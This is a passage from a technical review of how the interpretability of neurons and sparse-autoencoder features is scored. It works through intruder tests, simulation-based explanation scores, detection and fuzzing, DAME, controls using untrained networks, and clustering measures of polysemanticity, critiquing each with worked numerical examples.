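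$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$$

A majority vote would have counted this image as a definite instance. Replacing the flat 1% with SigLIP's prediction made the estimates even more accurate, but it made the human evaluation partly dependent on a model.

Testing each description cost $0.72, with 90 images per neuron and two workers per image. Oikarinen and colleagues compared five ways of producing descriptions on 200 neurons from two vision models. The best method, which fits a concept to the neuron's whole activation range, had an average correlation of 0.19. Two methods that use language models to write descriptions, largely from highly activating images, scored about 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues think that descriptions based on the top images are too specific to cover weaker activations. That is plausible, but the methods differ in other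 ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The best method also relies on SigLIP, though it scored highest under the flat 1% assumption as well.

### A two-concept neuron that passes

All these tasks measure whether a reader can tell which inputs activate a neuron. This can be easy even when the neuron is polysemantic. Suppose the nine strongest images for the cat-and-car neuron are five cat faces and four car fronts. A participant will choose a new image of a cat or a car over one of a mountain, so the neuron could score 100% in the forced-choice test.

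The machine score would be somewhat lower but would still favour the right answer. Suppose two images have a similarity of 0.8 if they share a theme and 0.2 otherwise, and the weakly activating images have nothing in common. The new cat has an average similarity of 0.53 to the strong references and 0.2 to the weak ones, a gap of 0.33. A neuron for cats alone would have a gap of 0.6. But a neuron for one concept whose images look only moderately alike could also have a gap of 0.33, so the score can't distinguish the two.

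For intruder detection, suppose that a feature responds equally often and equally strongly to two unrelated concepts, and that the reader recognises both. The four activating snippets can divide in three ways:

| Division of the four snippets | Probability | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| All from one concept | 12.5% | 100% |
| Three and one | 50% | 50% |
| Two and two | 37.5% | 100% |

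When the snippets split three and one between the two concepts, two snippets seem not to belong, and the reader has to guess which is the intruder. Otherwise, the intruder is the only snippet that doesn't share a concept with another. The reader's overall accuracy is 75%, which is higher than for the average feature in Paulo and Belrose's experiment. With three equally common concepts, the same calculation gives 56%, still almost three times chance.

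A feature that responds to two concepts scores even higher if they activate it at different strengths. In the invented neuron with strong A tokens and weak B tokens, the top decile is mostly A and nearly all the firings in the lower deciles are B. Snippets sampled from a single decile therefore mostly show one concept, and the reader would find the intruder almost every time. Drawing the intruder from another decile could reveal the difference, but it can't show whether the two groups of snippets are unrelated concepts or strong and weak forms of the same one.

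The correlation score penalises a description that leaves out a concept. If a neuron is on when A or B is present and off otherwise, and the two concepts are equally rare, the description "A" has a correlation of about 0.71, while "A or B" has a correlation of 1. Some of the methods that Oikarinen and colleagues discuss produce combined descriptions such as "dog OR cat".

A monosemantic neuron can also fail the intruder test. For example, a reader who doesn't decode the strings would struggle to spot the intruder for the third base64 feature whenever the intruder was also base64.

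Readers' mistakes in the intruder task may be more informative than their scores. If a neuron responds to one concept, wrong answers should fall on whichever activating snippet happens to look odd. If it responds to two equally common concepts, wrong answers should fall almost entirely in trials where three activating snippets show one concept and the fourth shows the other, and readers should pick that fourth snippet. The same pairs of snippets should also keep looking unrelated across trials. Researchers could check this with the answers they already collect.

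## Scoring a written explanation against activations

The intruder task tests whether a neuron's inputs belong together, but it doesn't require anyone to explain what they have in common, and most people who inspect a neuron want that explanation. One can test an explanation by giving it to someone who has never seen the neuron's activations and asking them to predict how the neuron responds to new text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used a language model both to write the explanation and to make the predictions. Many later scores for neurons and SAE features are variations on their method or attempts to fix it.

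### Predicting activations from a description

Bills and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, a language model with 307,200 neurons, and had GPT-4 describe each neuron from its five top-activating 64-token excerpts. According to Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, they set negative activations to zero, rescaled the rest and rounded them to whole numbers from 0 to 10 for the prompt. If a neuron was active on fewer than 20% of the tokens, the prompt listed only the active tokens, to avoid long runs of zeros.

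GPT-4 then acted as a simulator. Given the description and a new excerpt without activations, it predicted a whole number from 0 to 10 for every token. The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the real activations, calculated as in the crowdsourced test but over tokens instead of images. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in proportion to the activations and near 0 if the two are unrelated. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, so the simulator has to match the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

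Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" after a negation, and barely at all to "stop" elsewhere. Two descriptions of it could lead to these predictions:

| Token | We | don't | stop | , | but | the | bus | will | stop | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word *stop*" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
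| Predicted from "*stop* after a negation" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The broad description scores 0.75 and the accurate one 0.99. The broad one scores lower only because the excerpt happens to contain a "stop" that barely activates the neuron.

In GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. The square of a correlation is the share of variation the predictions account for, so even a score of 0.8 leaves 36% unexplained. Bills and colleagues found lower scores in larger models. They also found many neurons that seemed to respond to five or six different things.

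Low scores could mean that most neurons are polysemantic, or that GPT-4 describes them badly. Evidence suggests that at least some of the problem lies in the descriptions. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. For the same neurons, average scores rose when more capable models wrote the explanations, and also when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

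High-scoring explanations can also be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) read each of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons as a claim that the neuron activates on all the strings that refer to a concept and on no others. By this standard, even the most confident explanations had high error rates. The standard is stricter than correlation, since even weak firing on a few unrelated strings violates it, but it is close to what people usually mean when they say that a neuron "responds to" something.

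### Top text and random text

The score also depends on which excerpts the simulator is given. Bills and colleagues computed two versions, one on five excerpts drawn at random from the corpus and the other, called top-and-random, on five of the neuron's top-activating excerpts plus five random ones.

The scoring includes top excerpts because random ones may not activate a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose the "don't stop" neuron does not activate on other uses of the word and fires on one token in 100,000. Five random excerpts contain 320 tokens, so about 99.7% of the time none of them would activate the neuron. The correlation would then be undefined because all the neuron's activations would be zero.

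Adding top excerpts solves this but makes overly broad descriptions look accurate. If "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, ten times as often as the phrases that activate the neuron, the description "the word *stop*" has a correlation of only about 0.32 with the activations over the whole corpus. In a top-and-random sample, though, the five top excerpts contain "stop" only in the phrases that activate the neuron, and the 320 random tokens contain another "stop" in about 3% of samples. In the other 97%, the description scores a perfect 1.

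The example is based on a real neuron. Leo Gao, a member of Bills and colleagues' team, discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was also the first to notice that explanations were overly broad. He later led work on SAEs at OpenAI that criticised this kind of score. According to Zhang and Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) argued that a description can score well by covering the activations, even if it also covers a great deal else, and that this gets worse as features become sparser. A random excerpt is even less likely to contain a counterexample when the feature is rarer.

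Top-and-random sampling can also hide a second concept. Suppose the invented neuron, which fires strongly on concept A and weakly but nine times as often on concept B, is active on 1% of tokens. A sample of 640 tokens would contain five strong A tokens from the top excerpts and about six B tokens. A description that mentions only A would score about 0.95 on this sample, but 0.61 over the whole corpus if every firing had its concept's mean activation.

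With random excerpts alone, about 73% of samples would contain no A tokens, and in those the simulator would predict zero everywhere while the neuron responded to B. A large gap between the top-and-random score and the random-only score is therefore a warning that a description covers only the top of the range. A small gap is less reassuring, because neither score reveals that the description of "don't stop" is too broad.

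### Why the score does not measure monosemanticity

As in the crowdsourced test, a description scores higher if it lists all of a neuron's concepts. For the invented neuron, "A, or more weakly B" would score 1 over the whole corpus, up from 0.61. Zhang and Wang make this argument against explanation scores in general. The scores measure whether someone can convey what a feature responds to, and a list can often convey five unrelated concepts.

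They add that frequently firing features have an advantage here, because the explainer sees more varied examples and can list more of the concepts. Whether it lists them depends partly on how long a description may be, and several pipelines set no limit.

A monosemantic neuron can also score badly. The "don't stop" neuron responds to a single narrow concept, but with the description "the word *stop*" it scores 0.32 over the whole corpus. This is about half of what the invented two-concept neuron scores with a description of A alone, so ranking the two by score would wrongly place the two-concept neuron as the more monosemantic.

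The correlation also gives strong activations much more weight than weak ones. If the invented neuron's mean activation on B were 0.3 instead of 3, a description of A alone would score 0.99 over the whole corpus, even though 90% of the firings would still be on B.

A score is evidence about monosemanticity only when read together with the description. A description that names one concept and scores highly, both on text from the neuron's whole activation range and on likely counterexamples, is good evidence that the neuron is monosemantic, at least at the granularity of the description. Average scores over thousands of neurons don't provide this evidence, because they usually leave out how many descriptions join different concepts with "or".

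### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, since the simulator has to predict a value for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues propose tests that need less compute, in which a language model answers yes-or-no questions. They designed these tests for SAE features, which are inactive on nearly all tokens. Most of the variation in such a feature's activation is between active and inactive tokens, so a description that predicts only whether the feature is active captures most of that variation.

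In *detection*, the scorer reads a description and a set of short texts and decides which activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, each text has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether those tokens activate the feature. Fuzzing is closer to simulation because both depend on finding the right token, whereas detection only requires recognising the right kind of text.

Comparing the two scores can help show what a description is missing. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues note that descriptions which get the token right but leave out the context tend to score high on fuzzing and lower on detection. For example, the SAE feature that activates on "the" in mathematical prose might be described only as "the word *the*". In fuzzing, the scorer would accept texts in which "the" is marked and reject those in which other words are marked, and would nearly always be right. In detection, the scorer would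 accept most of the inactive texts too, because almost every text contains "the", and would do little better than chance.

Scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, would cost an estimated \$588 for detection and \$676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost about \$3,600 if the model's token probabilities are available and \$18,700 otherwise. The lower cost of detection and fuzzing makes it affordable to test a description on a wider range of texts.

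Two methods that need less computation, *surprisal* and *embedding* scoring, were less reliable. Surprisal scoring measures how much a description helps a language model predict a text, compared with a fixed dummy description. Embedding scoring converts the description and the texts into vectors and checks whether the description lies closer to the activating texts than to the others. To validate the scores, people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted about 700 texts on a four-point scale. The scores' rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding.

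Fuzzing therefore seems a decent substitute for human judgement, at roughly a fifth of the cost of the cheaper simulation. But the human rating scale ran from "not related" through "vaguely related" and "incomplete" to a description that fits, with no option for one that is too broad, so agreement with these ratings doesn't show that a score can detect descriptions that are too broad.

### Examples from the whole range

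Paulo, Mallen and colleagues also changed the examples given to the explainer. They compared descriptions written from a feature's top-activating texts with descriptions written from texts spread over its activation range. They tested both kinds of description on 100 activating texts, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 texts that didn't activate the feature.

Descriptions based on the top examples were concise and specific. Compared with descriptions based on the whole activation range, they were better at excluding texts that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the texts that did, especially in the lower deciles, and scored lower on average in both detection and fuzzing. Descriptions based on the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful. Sampling equally from each decile and sampling at random from all activating texts gave very similar results.

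The invented neuron shows why a description should be tested across the activation range. A description that mentions only A would fit about 10 of the 100 activating texts, because A makes up a tenth of the firings. If the scorer also rejected all 100 inactive texts, it would be right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. If the test used only top-activating and inactive texts, the scorer would be right every time. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues criticise existing evaluations for much the same problem, because researchers write descriptions from the top examples and then test them on a small part of the range.

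SAE features scored significantly higher than neurons in these tests. Keeping only the few most active neurons on each token made the neurons easier to describe, but they still scored much lower than the features. This is consistent with the blinded comparison by Bricken and colleagues, which also used examples from the whole range of activations. The same explainer described both neurons and features, so its weaknesses probably don't account for much of the gap, unless neurons tend to respond to subtler things than features do.

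Better sampling of activating texts doesn't help with descriptions that are too broad, because these fail on *inactive* texts. In the "don't stop" example, 100 random inactive texts of 32 tokens would contain about 0.3 irrelevant uses of "stop" in total. The description "the word *stop*" would therefore be right on more than 99% of the texts in the detection test.

EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, acknowledges in a blog post that randomly chosen counterexamples reveal little about whether a description is too broad. One proposal is to ask a language model to write texts that fit the description and then check whether they activate the feature. Given "stop", the model might write many sentences with an ordinary "stop", and if these don't activate the feature, the description is too broad. But the model can also miss part of what activates a feature, for instance by writing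 "don't stop" but not "won't stop". Another proposal is to take counterexamples from neighbouring features, which are likely to respond to similar texts. This seems more promising, because the most informative counterexamples are the ones that almost activate the feature.

### Checking the scores themselves

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues compare the many scores in use by writing each as a function of two lists, one of the neuron's activation on every input and one of whether each input contains the described concept. Simulation also fits this scheme, with the simulator's predictions in place of the concept labels.

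They illustrate the problem with a neuron that activates on pets and a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. *Recall* is the share of activating inputs that contain the concept, and *precision* is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. "Pet" scores 1 on both. "Animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, while "dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67. A combined measure, such as the overlap score from the pool-table example, separates all three concepts. The overlap score is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

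They derive two sanity checks from this that any score should pass. The missing labels test starts with the correct concept labels and deletes each positive label with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. They ran the tests on real vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

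Only 5 of the 18 scores passed. The table gives results on real neurons for some of them. The last column shows how reliably a score ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones, based on a separate experiment on neurons whose function is known, such as those in the output layer of an image classifier. A perfect score would get 1, and random guessing close to 0.

| Score | Reacts to a description that is too narrow | Reacts to one that is too broad | Ranks correct descriptions first |
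|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Correlation is the best score in the table when computed over all inputs, but it fails with top-and-random sampling. So the problem with the original explanation score is its sampling, not its formula. Oversampling strong activations makes the correlation behave like recall, which rises as a description gets broader. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in high-scoring explanations.

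Most of the failures occur with rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one input in 10,000, and the neuron detects it perfectly. Doubling the number of positive labels makes the description wrong on one input in 10,000, so simple accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.99%. Correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71 because it measures the errors relative to the concept's small variation. In the simulated tests, every score except recall fell noticeably when extra labels were added for concepts present in more than a tenth of the inputs. SAE features are usually much rarer than that.

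The result for balanced accuracy counts against detection, because a detection test with 100 activating and 100 inactive texts measures balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of text. Oikarinen and colleagues didn't run detection with a language model, but their result agrees with the "stop" calculation. Detection works well for finding descriptions that are too narrow, provided the activating texts cover the whole range, but poorly for finding ones that are too broad.

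Scores based on generated inputs have the opposite weakness. If a model writes or draws examples of "dog" to test the pet neuron, they will all activate it, and the test will never include a cat. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on generated inputs alone.

Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good score. The tests also don't check whether a description names one concept. The researchers count "A" alone as too narrow for a neuron that responds to A or B, so scores that pass are no closer to measuring monosemanticity than those that fail.

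Neuron to Graph (*N2G*) doesn't use language models to explain neurons. Its explanations are lists of short token sequences with wildcards, so the list for the "don't stop" neuron could include "don't stop" and "can't stop". A program can check these patterns against any amount of text. Gao and colleagues used this to measure separately how many of the matching tokens activate a feature and how many of the activations match a pattern. The patterns are precise and take little compute to check, but they can't express a concept that has no fixed wording, such as "text about fantasy games".

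### Ranking three examples

Detection and fuzzing treat a feature as on or off, so they can't test whether a description predicts *how strongly* the feature responds. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang propose a score that does, called Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME). A language model reads a description and three short texts, one each from the low, middle and high part of the feature's activations, and ranks the texts by predicted activation strength. The score is the share of questions in which all three are in the right order. Guessing among the six possible orders gives about 17%.

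This design avoids two problems with earlier scores. Every question contains a strongly activating text, so the test works equally well for rare features. The test also compares activations only by rank. Bills and colleagues instead divided the range up to the maximum into equal steps, so a single extreme value can push all the others into the lowest steps.

To check that DAME rewards accurate descriptions, Zhang and Wang made up 80 features, each activated strongly by one kind of scene, moderately by another and not at all by a third. For each feature, they compared the correct description with one that swapped the strong and moderate scenes. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. A score that predicts activations in discrete steps did so for 67, and scores that only distinguish active from inactive did so for at most 22.

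The result for the on-or-off scores was predictable because those scores depend only on which scenes activate the feature, and the two descriptions agree on that. The comparison with discrete steps is more informative, and DAME has a moderate advantage there. Neither comparison concerns monosemanticity, since the correct and reversed descriptions refer to the same scenes.

Zhang and Wang's other innovation is in how they choose which features to test. They define a feature's *dominance* on a token as its share of the total activation,

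$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

and average this over tokens. Most evaluations choose features at random, although a few features account for much of the activation. In the SAEs they examined, which had between 4,000 and 131,000 features, the ten that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on a token. Zhang and Wang therefore rank features by average dominance, divide them into four equal groups and test 20 from each. "Q1" in their results is the group of most dominant *features*. It has nothing to do with the strongest activations of any one feature.

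The study tested more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. The judge ranked the examples correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. This difference is small but highly significant ($p \approx 7 \times 10^{-8}$), and it appeared in 65% of the SAEs. It also varied by type of SAE. In BatchTopK SAEs, accuracy rose steadily from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant, while in Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, the most dominant features scored slightly higher than the rest.

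The difference remained at about two percentage points when Zhang and Wang compared dominant features with others that fired about equally often. It also persisted on a panel of 28 SAEs when descriptions could be 60 words long instead of 15. On six SAEs, it appeared with every combination of two explainers and two judges, but ranged from 3 to 19 points. This suggests that the absolute numbers depend heavily on the models that write and judge the descriptions.

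They also trained SAEs on artificial data built from 128 known concepts, so no language model was needed to judge the result. When a dominant feature fired, the concept it matched best was slightly less likely to be present than for other features, after correcting for how common each concept was. Dominant features also matched "A or B" combinations better than single concepts, with average correlations of 0.62 and 0.45. This is the study's most direct evidence that dominant features mix concepts, but it comes from artificial data.

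The finding is less secure for larger models. Zhang and Wang report that 41.7% of SAEs for Qwen3-8B, 50.0% for Qwen3-14B and 41.7% for Qwen3-32B showed lower accuracy for dominant features. If dominance made no difference, about half of the SAEs would be expected to show this by chance. Only the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, at 75%, resembled the main result. There is no sign of the effect for Qwen3, although Zhang and Wang present these figures as showing that it extends to larger models.

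### What DAME inherits from its examples

DAME's explainer sees only the 20 sequences that activate a feature most, so its descriptions have the usual weakness of relying on top-activating examples. Only the test can reveal this weakness, and how well it does so depends on where its three examples come from. The study's main text describes groups that divide a feature's whole activation range. In the detailed procedure in its appendix, however, the high group is the 20 sequences just below the ones the explainer saw, the middle group is the next 20, and the low group is the 20 weakest.

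For a feature that fires on thousands of sequences, the high and middle examples would then both come from the extreme top. For the invented neuron, both would be about A, and the low example would be about B or inactive. Given a description that mentions only A, the judge would put the low example last and guess the order of the other two, so it would be right half the time. A neuron that responds only to A would get about the same result if its description gave no clue about activation strength.

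If the groups divided all the firings into thirds, the test would be much more revealing. About 30% of the high examples would concern A, and the judge would have to guess the order of the remaining two. In the other 70% of cases, all three examples would concern B, and the judge would have to guess the whole order. Its accuracy would be about 27%, so the same neuron with the same description would score 50% or 27%, depending on which account of the procedure is right.

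DAME also limits descriptions to 15 words, to make the explainer look for a single concept instead of listing several. But a list can easily fit within the limit, as "cat faces, cat legs or the fronts of cars" is only nine words. The explainer also doesn't reliably follow the limit, and its descriptions averaged 23 words on the 28-SAE panel. To penalise such lists, a judge would have to count the unrelated concepts in each description.

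In their appendix, Zhang and Wang call a high DAME score checkable evidence relevant to monosemanticity, not proof, because predicting a feature's behaviour does not show how many concepts it represents. Despite the "monosemanticity" in its name, DAME is best understood as a more demanding test of whether a description predicts activations.

### Scores from untrained networks

Untrained networks are a useful control, like the random directions in BERT. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the activations, and used an automated pipeline to describe and score the features. These features scored about as well as those from trained models across a range of model sizes and layers.

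An SAE trained on a random network can still have features whose explanations score well. The network turns different tokens into different vectors, and the SAE is trained on real text, in which some tokens and combinations of tokens are more common than others. The SAE can easily learn a feature that fires on one word, such as *stop*, and "the word *stop*" would then be an accurate description with a high score.

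Such features can still be monosemantic despite the control. A feature that fires only on "stop" responds to one concept, whether or not the network has been trained. But the control undermines another inference people often draw from high scores, that the SAE has found concepts the network learned and uses. The relevant figure for that inference is how far the scores exceed those of an untrained copy of the same network.

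Average scores could hide differences between trained and random networks. A trained model could have a minority of features for abstract subjects, such as international conflict, alongside many features for single words, and still have the same average score as a random one. Comparing the descriptions as well as the scores would help to find such features, since an abstract description that predicts activations accurately should be much harder to obtain from random weights. Even among trained models, Zhang and Wang report that automated explanation scores in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, rarely showed statistically significant differences between SAE designs.

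## Measuring whether a neuron's inputs resemble one another

A poor description can give a monosemantic neuron a low score, as "the word *stop*" did. Similarity scores avoid this problem by directly measuring the similarity between inputs that activate a neuron. They serve the same purpose as the intruder task, but use a calculation instead of a reader.

Most scores for how similar a neuron's inputs are turn each input into a vector and compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The vectors can come from the network under study or from an encoder, a separate model that gives similar inputs similar vectors. For images, the usual encoder is CLIP, which was trained to match images with text. Some scores then sort the inputs into clusters, and others average the similarity over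 pairs of inputs.

### Clustering by what the neuron reads

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, needs no separate encoder. The method takes the vector $h$ that reaches the MLP layer and multiplies it, entry by entry, by the neuron's weights $w$:

$$e = h \odot w$$

The neuron's activation is the sum of the entries of $e$, plus a constant, passed through $\phi$. So $e$ records which parts of $h$ made the neuron fire. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1, 0) and receives three inputs:

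| Input | Incoming vector $h$ | Neuron embedding $e$ | Sum of $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (3, 0, 5) | (3, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Y | (0, 3, 5) | (0, 3, 0) | 3 |
| Z | (3, 0, −5) | (3, 0, 0) | 3 |

The incoming vectors of X and Y have a similarity of 0.74, but only because of their third entries, which the neuron ignores. The neuron embeddings of X and Y have a similarity of 0. The incoming vectors of X and Z are very different, with a similarity of −0.47, but their neuron embeddings are identical because the neuron fires on both for the same reason.

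Foote ran 10,000 web texts through GPT-2 Small and, for each neuron, kept up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of its maximum activation. An algorithm merged the most similar examples into clusters, and those into larger ones, until the remaining clusters were more than 0.5 apart, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Compared with clustering the incoming vectors alone, multiplying them by the neuron's input weights first reduced the median distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73.

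The main advantage of clustering is that an algorithm can sort far more examples than a person can read. In one neuron, examples of a common behaviour outnumbered those of a rare one by almost 50 to 1, so someone who read 20 of its examples at random would miss the rare behaviour about two times in three.

Foote proposes measuring polysemanticity by the number of clusters or the distances between examples. The number of clusters can overstate polysemanticity. Another neuron's examples formed six clusters, but two of them concerned numbers of events. A neuron might also recognise a cat by its face in one image and by its tail in another, giving two clusters for one concept. The 75% cutoff can instead understate polysemanticity. The invented neuron with strong A tokens and weak B tokens has a maximum activation of 10, so Foote's examples would all have activations of at least 7.5. They would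 exclude concept B, whose activations never exceed 6.

Foote also trained a small SAE on handwritten digits with an added penalty for dissimilar neuron embeddings. The average distance between a feature's inputs fell from 0.21 to 0.08, while the SAE's reconstructions became less accurate and the typical feature fired on 32 test images instead of 7. Foote suggests that the features became broader but more coherent. That may be right, but the lower distance is weak evidence for it, because the penalty trained the SAE to reduce almost the same quantity.

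Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, use the same product to split a neuron into subunits. They collect the $k$ places in a set of images where the neuron is most active, compute $h \odot w$ for each, rescale the results to length one and cluster them. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of clusters and leaves out ambiguous points. Each cluster becomes a subunit and receives a share of the neuron's weights.

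Suppose a neuron has weights (2, 3, 1) and two clusters of inputs, dogs and violins. If its response to the dogs depends mostly on the first entry of $h$, its response to the violins mostly on the second, and neither clearly on the third, the dog subunit gets the weights (2, 0, 0.5) and the violin subunit gets (0, 3, 0.5). The subunits' values always add up to the original neuron's value before $\phi$, so splitting the neuron doesn't change the network's output.

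On the vision model DINOv2, the coherence of the top-activating examples rose from 36.2 for the original neurons to 64.9 for the subunits. The best SAE that Bağcı and colleagues tested scored 56.9. Three vision-language models ranked the subunits second among twelve methods and the original neurons ninth. The third measure, how well a single concept predicts a unit's activations over the whole dataset, rose from 10.5 to 34.1. This is encouraging because the clusters come only from strong activations, so the improvement could have been limited to those.

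However, coherence would also rise if the method split a neuron for dogs into subunits for different breeds. The higher scores therefore show that the subunits are narrower than the neurons, but not how often the neurons mixed unrelated concepts. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that all such measures are proxies.

### Clustering with a separate encoder

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, run a neuron's top-activating images through an encoder such as CLIP, after cropping each one to the part that made the neuron fire. In their ImageNet experiments, they use about 30 images per neuron. One of their measures, *clarity*, is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of these images. Their *polysemanticity* measure splits the images into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and compares the sums $u_1$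 and $u_2$:

$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \cos(u_1, u_2)$$

The general formula allows more clusters, but they use two throughout.

Together, these two measures can distinguish cases that the machine interpretability score of Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel does not. Suppose a neuron's 30 images are 15 cats and 15 cars, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.2 between them. Their clarity is 0.54. A second neuron, with a similarity of 0.54 between every pair of images, has the same clarity. But splitting the first neuron's images into cats and cars gives a polysemanticity of 0.78, while splitting the second neuron's images into equal halves gives 0.05.

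The weakness of the polysemanticity measure is that it ignores cluster sizes. For 29 cats and one car, the measure would be 0.79 if the algorithm put the car in its own cluster, slightly higher than for the even mixture. A single stray image can therefore make a neuron look highly polysemantic, so one should check the cluster sizes too.

Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 people to judge examples and found correlations above 0.74 between their measures and the human judgements. Agreement on the similarity between two concepts varied with the encoder and was higher for newer versions of CLIP. But the participants judged the same kind of top-activating examples that the encoder processed, so the study shows that the measures describe these examples well without testing whether the examples represent the neuron's behaviour.

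Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, combine three measures of the clusters among a neuron's top 50 image patches:

$$\text{PSI} = \hat S \cdot \hat Q \cdot \hat D$$

$\hat S$ measures how well CLIP's vectors for the patches separate into clusters, and $\hat Q$ measures how closely the clusters match the dataset's class labels. For $\hat D$, they find the two phrases from a list of 1,602 that best fit each cluster, and measure how much better the first fits than the second. They compare each measure with 20 randomised versions and convert it to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product of the three numbers, so it is high only if all three are high.

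In the image classifier ResNet-50, one channel with a high index had patches that formed two clusters of similar size, one of column-like structures and one of foliage. Another channel that fired consistently on dog faces had a lower index. Channels in the last group of layers scored higher than those in the group before it, which Gupta and Kumar take as evidence that polysemanticity increases with depth.

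I doubt this conclusion, because nothing in the index measures whether the clusters are *unrelated*.

 For each patch, $\hat S$ starts from the silhouette coefficient,

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the patch's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Two dog breeds with $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.1$ get a coefficient of 0.8, and so do dogs and cars with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1$. $\hat Q$ can be high for the breeds as well, if the dataset has a class for each. $\hat D$ compares phrases within one cluster and never compares the clusters with each other. The higher index in later layers may only mean that patches there sort more neatly by class.

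Gupta and Kumar describe making the randomised versions for $\hat S$ by rotating all of a neuron's vectors together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the silhouette coefficient can't change either, apart from small differences in how the clustering algorithm starts. Nearly every neuron should then be at chance level on $\hat S$, yet they report that $\hat S$ separates real neurons from randomised ones perfectly in the last layers, so their calculation probably differs from their description. The rankings are also unstable. Ranking neurons by their top 40 patches instead of their top 50 gave a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original ranking, and replacing the text encoder gave a correlation of about 0.21 for the measure behind $\hat D$.

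Gupta and Kumar then tested the clusters on ten neurons with a high index by replacing the image patch that most activated each neuron. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15 relative to the neuron's typical range. A patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it significantly, as did a patch from an unrelated neuron.

They read this as causal evidence that the clusters are real, and it does suggest that the clusters differ in some way that affects the neuron's response. But the patches in the other cluster are also among the neuron's 50 strongest, so a neuron that responds to both concepts should respond strongly to them too. Perhaps the response also depends on a patch's surroundings, and foliage pasted into a picture of columns no longer has the right ones. If so, the drop comes from the mismatch between patch and background, and is not evidence that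 the neuron responds to two concepts.

### Clusters of text

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) applies clustering to language models. For each neuron or SAE feature, PRISM selects 1,000 texts from the top 1% by average activation, turns them into vectors with a text encoder, and sorts them into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 strongest texts. The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the five descriptions, so a *low* score indicates a polysemantic neuron.

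This score uses written descriptions only to compare the clusters, not to predict activations. The descriptions help when one concept occurs in many settings. A feature for expressions of time might have five clusters, including ones for news, recipes and sport, but all five descriptions would mention time, so the score would be high. Kopf and colleagues show a feature of this kind. They also show a neuron in GPT-2 XL that earlier work had labelled possibly monosemantic but for which PRISM found very diverse concepts. In a small study, seven people rated eight examples, and their ratings agreed well with the scores. For one polysemantic neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and the score was 0.38.

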